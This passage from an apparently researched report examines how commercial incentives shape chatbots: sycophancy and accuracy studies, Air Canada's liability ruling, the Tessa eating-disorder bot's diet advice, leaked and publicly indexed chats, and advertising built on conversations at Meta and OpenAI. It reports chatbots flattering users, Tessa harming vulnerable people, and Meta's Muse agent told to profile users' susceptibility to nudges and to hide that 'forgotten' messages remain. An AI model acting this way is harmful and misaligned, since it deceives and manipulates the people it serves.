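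This is a serious challenge, though it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models stayed so accurate. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim's team and only small models, both of which probably increase the side effects of retraining. They also scored the medical questions as multiple choice. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models mostly kept their accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge too, so the format may miss an effect that appears in open conversation. But blunt replies might themselves improve accuracy, in which case the cold models' results would understate the damage from retraining. Warmth probably does add errors, especially when a user is upset or mistaken, but the 7.43 points may overstate its contribution.

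Shi and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini's score on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62% when they told it to be warm throughout. When they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts, it scored higher than with any other prompt they tried. An operator that wants a friendly chatbot can therefore avoid at least some of this loss of accuracy by choosing its instructions carefully.

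Telling a chatbot to put accuracy first can make it less supportive. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When instructed to prioritise accuracy, all eight became less sycophantic, but seven also failed significantly more often to acknowledge feelings or choices that deserved support. A patient who has just received a diagnosis may need both correct survival figures and kindness, and a blunt chatbot could drive that patient to a friendlier but less accurate one.

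The warmth experiments show only that commercial harm is possible. A warmer manner, which operators have reason to want, can make answers worse in a laboratory, but the experiments don't show that any operator accepted worse medical advice in return for more use. Ibrahim and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update as a sign that the problem has reached real products, but OpenAI traced that failure mainly to user feedback, so it is weak evidence for an effect of tone alone.

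### Who pays for a wrong answer

When a chatbot gives bad advice, the user suffers the consequences first. Whether the company has to compensate them depends on what they can prove, as a case about an airline ticket shows.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's date, even after they had travelled. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied. The airline refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out claims after travel.

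In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

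The airline kept money because of its chatbot's mistake, but nothing in the decision suggests it wanted the mistake. The airline admitted the "misleading words" and said it would correct them. Moffatt won because there was a screenshot of the chatbot's promise, a written policy that contradicted it and a loss anyone could calculate. A patient who waited two days on a chatbot's advice would have to show what an earlier visit would have changed, which is much harder. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal and concerned a company's statements about its own fares, so it doesn't settle who is liable for general medical advice.

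The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put vulnerable people at greater risk. It had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*. In March 2023 the helpline's staff voted to form a union. Four days after the result became official, NEDA told the four staff members that it was replacing them with a chatbot, according to an account by one of them, Abbie Harper, quoted in Vice's *Eating disorder helpline fires staff, transitions to chatbot after unionization*. NEDA later said that closing the helpline and using the chatbot, Tessa, were separate decisions.

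Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa that May. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that the chatbot told her to aim to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is common dieting advice, but it is dangerous for someone with anorexia. NEDA took Tessa down within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

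The psychologists who built Tessa gave it only prewritten replies because they thought generative AI was not ready for these patients. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a feature that could compose new answers. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract allowed the change, but NEDA's chief executive said the charity had never heard of it and would not have approved it. The new feature may not explain all of Tessa's bad advice. In October 2022 another specialist complained that Tessa was telling people to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Cass said those words came from the prewritten script, but the psychologist who led the design team denied that her team had written them.

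Neither organisation earned anything from the diet advice. NEDA is a charity, and Cass ran Tessa as a free service. Money may have influenced the earlier choice to rely on software instead of paid staff, and Harper's account of the timing suggests the union as another possible motive. Each organisation could also blame the other, so users had no clear idea who was responsible for checking what Tessa told them. Maxwell recognised the danger because of her own illness and her work in the field, but someone in the first weeks of an eating disorder might have followed the diet.

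## Private chats exposed to the public or used to target advertising

Anyone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a diet leaves a chat log behind. Other people can read that log if a confusing button leads the user to publish it, or if the operator fails to secure its database. The operator can also use the log for a new purpose, such as choosing advertisements. Accidental exposure, unlike advertising, may have no commercial cause beyond a company's reluctance to spend money on preventing it.

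### Buttons that published private chats

Meta launched its standalone Meta AI app in April 2025 around a public feed called Discover. The feed showed users' images and conversations, and many of those users seemed unaware of this, according to The Verge's *Meta made its own AI-generated clickbait news feed*. Users posted by tapping a Share button at the top right of the chat. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a PCMag report that the button did not indicate where the post would appear. Some users probably expected it to open a menu for sending something to a friend, as share buttons do in most phone apps.

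CPO Magazine reported that the feed included material for a court case, with the participants' names, and audio recordings that seemed to contain children's voices. Readers could sometimes click through to the poster's profile. Nobody seems to have counted the accidental posts, which would be difficult because an embarrassing post looks the same whether or not its author meant to publish it.

Meta responded that chats were private by default and that users could withdraw a post. Voice of Nigeria's *Meta AI searches made public* reports that Meta also pointed to a pop-up that read "Prompts you post are public and visible to everyone". CPO Magazine describes this warning as an addition, so it is unclear how many of the early posters saw it. More than 10,000 people signed *Meta* (2025), a Mozilla Foundation petition for a clearer design. The petition reports that Meta responded by "briefly"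 making a warning screen mandatory. By June 2026 Meta had removed the feed.

ChatGPT users had to create a public link to a chat and then tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" before OpenAI made the chat searchable. Smaller text below the label read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) explains how users could misunderstand this, which many programmers could not see. Users had to know that a link can be public and still hard to guess, and that a website can decide whether search engines list its pages. Many people also click through such boxes without reading them. Since hardly anyone wants a private chat to appear in Google, users could reasonably assume that the box meant something else.

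A researcher collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that had appeared in Google's results, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Early reports had put the number at just over 4,500. The conversations included apparent non-disclosure agreements and accounts of relationship problems, but also many requests for LinkedIn posts. The total is fewer than one conversation for every 5,000 people who used ChatGPT each week that spring, and some users must have meant to publish theirs.

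OpenAI removed the checkbox around the start of August 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a "short-lived experiment" to help people find useful conversations and said OpenAI was working to get the chats out of search engines, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone* (2025) reports that nearly 50,000 conversations disappeared from Google's index, but 110,000 remained in the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Another search of the archive found more than 130,000 chats from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and other chatbots, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*.

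Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, gave users no such choice. When a user pressed the share button, xAI published a link to the chat on Grok's website and let search engines index it, without warning the user. Search engines listed more than 370,000 of these chats, as Nolan reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (2025). They contained medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes traced two of the users, and neither knew that their chats were public. Weeks earlier, Musk had used OpenAI's embarrassment to promote Grok as an alternative.

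ChatGPT had many more users than Grok but exposed roughly a quarter as many conversations, so its checkbox probably prevented many accidental exposures. The two counts come from different searches, so the ratio is rough.

The problem returned in July 2026, when Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and cryptocurrency wallet keys (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*). Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines a list of shared chats, and that people who share a conversation are making it public. The search soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened for anyone who had them.

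Sending a link to a colleague is a different decision from publishing a conversation to everyone who uses Google, though Anthropic is right that these users pressed a share button. An operator can let users share links while keeping the conversations out of search results. By July 2026 the companies also had plenty of warning. Google had removed conversations with its own chatbot, Bard, from search results in 2023, and Forbes had reported the same problem with Claude in 2025.

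Operators benefit when people share chats, because each shared chat is free advertising for the chatbot. Meta's feed also filled an otherwise empty app, and Willison thought it was there to show newcomers what the app was for. Operators therefore have a reason to make sharing easy, but not to expose people who wanted privacy, which brought them only bad publicity. The exposures were more likely careless than deliberate, although carelessness becomes harder to excuse each time another company repeats the mistake.

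### Databases left open

Exposure through a chat link starts with the user sharing the chat, but if an operator fails to secure its database, even users who never share anything can lose their privacy.

Chatbot apps usually store conversations on rented cloud servers. Before releasing a conversation, a server should check who is asking and whether that person may see it. In two large leaks, the developers had left out or misconfigured these checks, so outsiders could read conversations without stealing a password or breaking encryption.

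In August 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews found an open server belonging to the Hong Kong developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The server passed messages between users and their companions, and anyone who found its address could read them. It exposed about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. The data contained no names or email addresses, but it included internet addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match with data from other leaks.

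The other leak came from Chat & Ask AI, a "wrapper" app, which passes users' messages to models made by companies such as OpenAI and Google and shows the replies. In January 2026 a security researcher who goes by Harry found that the app's database let anyone who signed in read everybody's records. He could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app's developer, Codeway, fixed the fault within hours of hearing from him.

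These figures come to about 12 messages per user for the wrapper and more than 100 for the companion apps. A leak from a companion app can therefore reveal much more about each user, even if it exposes far fewer people.

Users of a wrapper also have to trust both the app's developer and the model's maker. Codeway held the copies of Chat & Ask AI conversations that leaked, so OpenAI's or Google's security could not have protected them. Someone who chose the app because it ran on a well-known model may have assumed that the model's maker was looking after the conversation.

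Neither developer gained anything from its leak, except perhaps the time saved by skipping a proper security check. A free app run by volunteers could have made the same mistake. In a wider scan, Harry found similar faults in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he examined, which suggests that developers neglect security generally. When the app is a chatbot, that neglect can expose unusually intimate data.

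### What ordinary chats reveal

A chat log can reveal personal details that the user never stated. Fast Company Middle East's *You may not notice if an AI chatbot responds with ads* gives two examples. A request for help with an essay on the history of American fiction suggests that the user is a student, and a request for quick weeknight dinners suggests a working parent. The article also cites a 2024 study showing that language models can infer personal data and preferences from routine queries.

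Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured the accuracy of such guesses in *Beyond Memorization* (2024). They gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, income and place of residence. GPT-4, the best model, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. In one example, a writer reveals that they live in Melbourne by complaining about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city. Private chats would probably reveal more, because people are less guarded in them than when writing for strangers.

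Guesses also become more certain as clues accumulate, which a calculation with invented numbers can show. Suppose that one in 50 of a chatbot's users is pregnant, so that the odds are 1 to 49. A user asks which cheeses are pasteurised, then about loose-fitting office clothes, and later how to sleep comfortably on one side. If each question is five times as common among pregnant users as among others, and the questions are otherwise unrelated, then

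odds after three questions = (1 ÷ 49) × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 2.55

That is a probability of about 72%, up from 2%, even though the user has not mentioned pregnancy. The questions would overlap somewhat, so the actual figure would be lower. But an advertiser doesn't need certainty, because showing pram advertisements to a group in which half the people are pregnant is far more profitable than showing them to everyone.

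A rule that protects only sensitive topics may not keep sensitive facts private. An operator could exclude every conversation about health and still learn about a pregnancy from a user's questions about cheese and clothes.

### Meta's use of AI chats for advertising

Meta (2025) announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms. The change took effect on 16 December. It covers typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI, which had more than a billion monthly users. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and advertisements for boots.

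Meta said it would not choose advertisements on the basis of conversations about people's health, politics, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, or membership of a trade union. The list resembles the special categories of data in European privacy law. It leaves out debt, divorce, grief and loneliness, which people also discuss with chatbots. Some of these could make people easier to sell to. The promise covers only advertisements, although the new policy also applies to recommended posts. Meta made no commitment about what it might infer from conversations on other topics.

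Users can adjust the advertisements they see in their settings, but the only way to keep their conversations out of the system is not to use Meta AI, as Roytburg reports in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (2025). WhatsApp is a partial exception, because Meta does not use conversations there to personalise its other apps unless the user has linked the accounts.

The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it excluded conversations from before 16 December, according to Fortune's *Meta to use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025). Meta said only that it hoped to extend the change everywhere. The British exemption came days after the Information Commissioner's Office (2025), the UK's privacy regulator, said that making targeted advertising a standard condition of using Facebook and Instagram was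 "not in line with UK law". The regulator welcomed Meta's decision to ask British users for consent. Meta can evidently run its services while giving people a choice, at least where a regulator requires it.

Meta's commercial motive is clear, but how much users lose is open to dispute. Advertising provides about 98% of the company's revenue, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI would eventually earn money from advertisements or subscriptions.

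Meta called the change a "natural progression" of what it already did with likes and posts. Christy Harris, who manages its privacy policy, told reporters that people already assumed their chats influenced the advertisements they saw, and that Meta wanted to warn them before it began. The Elon University poll gives some support to the claim about what people assumed, since most companion users had little confidence in the privacy of their chats. Those who want a free assistant and don't mind targeted advertisements may lose very little. But people who expect a company to use their chats may still object to it. A conversation in which someone explains why they want to leave their job also reveals much more than a like.

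Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Roytburg that people confide in chatbots under an "illusion of privacy". She also worried that Meta now had more reason to keep users talking, and that its chatbot might start nudging them to disclose things that would make them easier to target, though she had not observed it doing so.

Meta said it would not put advertisements inside the conversations, but a message can still earn it money later, on Instagram, if it reveals something useful about the person who wrote it. Meta learns almost nothing new from a user's tenth question about hiking boots, whereas a first mention of a house move could interest banks, furniture shops and broadband companies. A company that earns money this way has more incentive to encourage varied, revealing conversations than long ones. Friendly questions about the user's life would encourage such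 conversations, but they would also make the chatbot better company, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the questions were meant to benefit the user or the advertising business.

### What the privacy policies allow

Meta changed Facebook's privacy policy to include interactions with its AI. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compares the old and new versions for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. The new policy covers prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback. It also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, so someone who avoids the chatbot can still appear in its records. Meta may use all this to measure and personalise advertising and to develop its AI, and may share information with others, including law enforcement.

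When it revised its policy, Meta deleted a statement that it would not share identifying information, such as usernames, with third parties unless the user had put it in a message to the AI. It also deleted details about what information determines the advertisements people see. The first deletion does not prove that Meta began sharing usernames, but users can no longer hold the company to that written assurance.

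Using chats to train models is much more common than using them for advertising. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Jennifer King at Stanford University, examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. The training data could include health information and uploaded files, and four of the companies appeared to include children's chats. The policies often left out essential information about the companies' practices.

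A company may do less with chats than its policy permits. Training on chats is easier to defend than using them to target advertisements, because examples of where a model misunderstood people help to make the next one better for everyone. Several of the companies let users opt out. But most people never change a default setting, so a company that trains on chats unless users object will collect far more than one that asks first, and the choice of default is a commercial decision. Keeping the logs indefinitely also increases what a leak could expose.

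Smaller companion apps have had worse policies. In February 2024, Mozilla reviewed 11 romantic chatbots, including Replika, whose operator Italy later fined, and gave all of them its privacy warning. Ten might share or sell personal data, and about half did not let all users delete theirs. Mozilla counted an average of 2,663 trackers a minute, though a single app raised that average considerably by setting off more than 24,000 in its first minute. Trackers are pieces of code that send information about a user's activity to other companies, often for advertising. The review is nearly three years old, so it describes the industry's early practices and can't be relied on for what a particular app does today.

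### Muse and the promise to keep chats from advertisers

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a user's email, book travel and pay for purchases. Meta (2026) said Muse does not share conversations, or the data it stores for the user, with Meta's advertising systems. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's data centres. Muse contains no advertisements and has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*.

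Meta therefore applies opposite rules to two of its assistants. A chat with Meta AI about hiking may lead to an advertisement for boots, while the same chat with Muse should not. The difference suggests that Meta recognised that people would not give an assistant access to their inboxes on the usual terms. This is evidence that concern about privacy can restrain an operator when it needs users' trust to sell something new.

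The Next Web points out that the promise is a policy, which Meta could revoke, and that nothing in the system's design enforces it. Meta has said that later in 2026 it will offer a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, which would be much stronger protection because Meta could not read the data. Meanwhile, Meta can use the queries people send to its models through Muse unless they switch this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

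Muse also collects more than users are likely to type into Meta AI. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions, which users can open. Every hour, Muse updates files on the user and on people in the user's chats and emails, including people who have never used Muse. The files record friendships, disputes and goals that the user has "not said out loud". They also note which prompts work best on the user; one example describes someone who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

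An assistant needs some of this information to do useful things, such as planning a dinner party around guests who have fallen out or sending a reminder at a convenient hour. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. It said that Muse remembers what matters to people to help them, and that users control what it can access. Making the instructions available for inspection is also more than most operators do.

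Two of the instructions are harder to defend as help for the user. When a user asks Muse to forget something, it may delete what it has learned while the original message stays in the chat, and Meta tells it not to point this out. Meta also tells Muse to pass on lessons about what works, including when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta said it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole. Removing the names protects individuals, but even anonymous knowledge of how to influence people is valuable to a company that sells advertising. Nothing TIME found shows that Meta's advertising business has received these lessons.

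Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multistate investigation into reports that Meta's AI agent, Muse, profiled users and showed some of them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). If the reports about bank balances are accurate, Muse had the kind of serious security failure that separate virtual machines should prevent. Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

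*UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ICO and Britain's competition and financial regulators all published statements within hours of Muse's UK launch on 24 November. The ICO's chief executive, Paul Arnold, said he had told Meta before the launch that users must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses their data. The instruction about forgetting would be a good place to start, since users who wrongly believe a message is gone have no reason to delete it.

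## Advertising in ChatGPT

Meta was an advertising company long before it began using people's chats to choose advertisements, but OpenAI was not. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertisements in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and said the company would turn to them only as a last resort, according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). By February 2026 ChatGPT was showing advertisements.

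### From last resort to a billion dollars a year

Cost is the most likely reason for the reversal. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in the United States, both in the free version and in Go, a subscription at $8 a month. More expensive plans would not carry them. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), set out five principles:

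- Mission alignment: advertising serves the aim of making AI available to more people.
- Answer independence: advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always labels them and keeps them separate.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps chats private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for advertising, and will always have some way to avoid advertisements.
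- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February with logged-in adults. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had launched advertising in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, reports that advertisers in one country could buy ads in April, and that those in 63 countries could by 24 September. A month later, OpenAI said the programme reached 89 countries.

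The advertising formats also changed. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by a business. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format. These advertisements show a product in use, and OpenAI planned to test them first while ChatGPT was generating an image for the user, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion* (2026).

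The latest official revenue figure appears to be in OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 31 August OpenAI put advertising revenue at an annualised $1 billion, the amount it would earn in a year at its current pace. That is about 0.4% of Google's search revenue. But AdExchanger's *At its first-ever Cannes, OpenAI says we are clearly in the advertising* reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion within four years, a level Meta took 17 years to reach. OpenAI's advertising revenue would have to roughly triple every year to meet that forecast.

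### How an advertisement gets chosen

One system writes the reply to each message, and another looks for an advertisement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises how the second one works. Suppose a user on the free plan asks for recipes for a Mexican dinner party.

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses them to find advertisements on similar subjects.
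2. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and nominates candidates, perhaps a hot sauce and a grocery delivery service.
3. Filters check each candidate for relevance and likely engagement. They also apply OpenAI's policies and the advertiser's targeting and budget, and remove duplicates.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check drops an advertisement that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.
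6. ChatGPT shows the advertisement below its reply, marked as sponsored. A separate model writes a neutral introduction to it.

The system always uses the current conversation to choose which advertisements to show. If the user has left personalisation on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memory of the user and the user's responses to earlier advertisements.

Advertisers have only loose control over where their advertisements appear. They can supply "context hints", which describe suitable topics, but these do not guarantee a place in any particular conversation. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system writes its own queries and matches advertisements to them, and that advertisers cannot see these queries. Asad Awan, who works on advertising at OpenAI, explained in AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window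 on Its Ad Ambitions* that OpenAI has to do the matching for advertisers because it does not share the conversation with them.

The company's help page for advertisers, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It does not give the formula, but in the usual version the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. With invented numbers:

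| Advertiser | Highest bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot sauce maker | $3.00 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Grocery delivery | $5.00 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

The hot sauce maker wins and pays $2.22 a click, because 2.22 × 0.9 is about the runner-up's score of 2.0. The weighting favours users because a less relevant seller has to bid far more, but that seller can still win. The grocery service could take the spot by bidding more than $6.75.

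When the test began in February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers competed, it would first show the advertisement most relevant to the chat. Within eight months, it had changed the auction so that it also takes into account how much each advertiser will pay. None of the five principles forbids this, because they govern the answer and not the choice of advertisement.

OpenAI has also taken a larger role in writing the advertisements. Since October, it has been able to change an advertiser's headline, translate the text, resize the images and choose where the link leads, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026).

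### What advertisers learn, and what they tell OpenAI

Advertisers receive totals for views, clicks, spending and purchases, but not the chats. Southern reports that OpenAI has no plans to show them which prompts their advertisements appeared beside.

Clicking an advertisement can still reveal something about the user to the advertiser. According to the help page, advertisers can add their own tracking codes to their links. A furniture shop could write one advertisement for people moving out after a separation, give it a unique code, and reasonably guess that anyone who arrived through it was in that situation. The guess would be imperfect, because the shop cannot choose the conversations, and OpenAI says it has guardrails against very narrow targeting. Search advertising has the same weakness, but a chatbot may have matched the advertisement to a long and personal account of the separation.

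OpenAI also learns about users from advertisers. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tools, introduced in May, that advertisers can use to report what users do after clicking an advertisement. The first is a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website that reports actions such as purchases. The second, the Conversions API, lets the advertiser's own servers send the same kind of report. According to documentation from Branch, a company that measures advertising, the link in an advertisement carries an identifier called "oppref". Branch captures this identifier when the user clicks and sends it back to OpenAI with any later purchase, so that the purchase can be matched to the click.

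OpenAI can use data it collects from advertisers to find out which advertisements led to sales, and only OpenAI also has the conversations. It says this data helps it show more relevant advertisements. That is true, but OpenAI also learns from the data which kinds of conversation end in a purchase. The privacy principle doesn't cover this data because it applies only to what OpenAI gives to advertisers.

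By August advertisers could also use "custom audiences". On other platforms this usually means uploading a list of existing customers, so that the platform can show them ads or exclude them.

The claim that is hardest to reconcile with the privacy principle comes from a partner, StackAdapt, a Toronto company that buys advertising for brands. It announced on 27 October that its clients could now show more advertisements, on streaming television and other websites, to people who had viewed an advertisement in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) points out in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that a view matters more than a click because it happens entirely inside ChatGPT, whereas someone who clicks lands on the advertiser's site, which can record the visit. StackAdapt did not explain how it learns who saw which advertisement.

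OpenAI says advertisers receive only aggregate figures. If StackAdapt can recognise individual viewers, some information about individuals must be leaving OpenAI, though not necessarily anything from their chats. StackAdapt may be describing something more modest, such as targeting groups of people who resemble the viewers. Its announcement named no clients and gave no results, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise. OpenAI could easily clear this up by publishing what it sends to partners.

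The principle protects "your conversations with ChatGPT", which may not include conversations with Sponsored Agents, such as one run for a hotel chain. A user who has just told ChatGPT about a tight budget might repeat it to the hotel chain's agent, in a similar-looking chat, without thinking about who can read it.

### Free access and the price of avoiding advertisements

OpenAI's main justification for advertising is that it pays for free access. Advertising revenue of a billion dollars a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, is about $1 each. If a reply costs 0.2 cents, the made-up figure used earlier, $1 pays for 500 replies, or almost ten a week for a year. Many people ask ChatGPT less than that, so advertising could already cover much of the cost of serving light users if real costs are close to that figure. OpenAI could show whether the money goes toward better free service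 by reporting how its free limits have changed as advertising has grown.

Users of the free version can also switch advertisements off if they accept fewer free messages a day. Meta offers no such choice to people who use its AI. The option also makes clear to users what they get in return for seeing advertisements. People who use ChatGPT heavily and cannot afford a subscription will find it hardest to accept fewer messages, and they may include those who confide in it most. OpenAI mentions the option only for the free version, so Go subscribers, who already pay $8 a month, apparently have to move to a more expensive plan to avoid them.

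Users can turn off personalisation, delete their advertising data and see a history of the advertisements they were shown. For *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, Jason Snyder, a lawyer at the NAI, an industry body for advertising technology companies, used screenshots from May 2026 to check the notices around the advertisements. Volkswagen and Hilton advertisements were both labelled as sponsored, but only Volkswagen's linked to an explanation of advertising and personalisation. Snyder complains that users do not always see this explanation. His complaint deserves some weight because the NAI has an interest in the success of chatbot advertising, since its members include Adobe, Criteo and Kargo, which all work with OpenAI on it.

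### Children and sensitive conversations

OpenAI does not show advertisements to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. It also keeps advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". These exclusions go further than the five principles, and they cost OpenAI money because drug companies and political campaigns pay well to reach people.

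OpenAI's advertising policy, which Snyder quotes, rules out advertisements in "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys". How much this protects users depends on how those terms are defined, and Snyder would like clearer definitions of both. University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives an example of what such terms might miss. Someone who asks how to wind down after a stressful day has not mentioned health, but an advertisement for alcohol delivery could still do harm. The policy that Snyder later examined lists regulated goods among the subjects unsuitable for advertising, but it is unclear whether a question about relaxing would trigger that rule.

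One of OpenAI's own success stories shows how hard it can be to separate health from other topics. Newsroom America reports that WeightWatchers won customers through ChatGPT at a cost 15.3% lower than its average for paid search, according to a measurement partner. If the exclusion of health conversations works, those customers were not discussing their health at the time, but they may have been asking about recipes or exercise. An advertisement for a diet programme probably did most of them no harm, but people with eating disorders also ask about recipes, and it could harm them.

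The promise also concerns where an advertisement appears, and does not clearly cover whether OpenAI may use what it learns from a sensitive chat to choose later advertisements if personalisation is on. A user could discuss insomnia on Monday and see no advertisements, then see one for mattresses on Thursday when asking about bedroom paint. OpenAI may well prevent this, but the wording of the January announcement would allow it.

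Outsiders may soon get some evidence on where ads appear in ChatGPT, because two companies that check ad placement, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, are developing evaluations with OpenAI. Integral's chief executive said its tests would assess OpenAI's safeguards across many scenarios without exposing real users' conversations. These companies serve advertisers who don't want their brands beside upsetting material. That aim only partly matches what vulnerable users need, since a brand would consider it safe to advertise in a cheerful chat with a lonely person who has come to depend on ChatGPT.

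### Hitzig's resignation

Two days after the American test began, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over it in an article for *The New York Times*. She was concerned about what users had already told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, though she did not argue that advertising is always wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her calling these disclosures "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Users had made them before ChatGPT carried advertising, so they had no reason to hold back.

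She also doubted that the principles would last. She wrote that OpenAI was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026), and compared its path to Facebook's. Her prediction is about incentives, so it could come true even if the people who wrote the principles were honest.

Hitzig ends *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* with the two outcomes she fears most. In one, AI manipulates those who use it for free, and in the other, only people with money can use it. To avoid both, she proposes that business customers subsidise free users, that independent bodies get real power over how companies use data, or that users govern their data through cooperatives. Her example of a cooperative is MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

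OpenAI does not seem to have answered her by name, but its general reply is that the safeguards hold. In May, Awan told reporters that advertisements "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The company can also use her second fear to defend advertising, which it presents as the way to keep ChatGPT from becoming a product for the well-off. Neither reply addresses her point about incentives.

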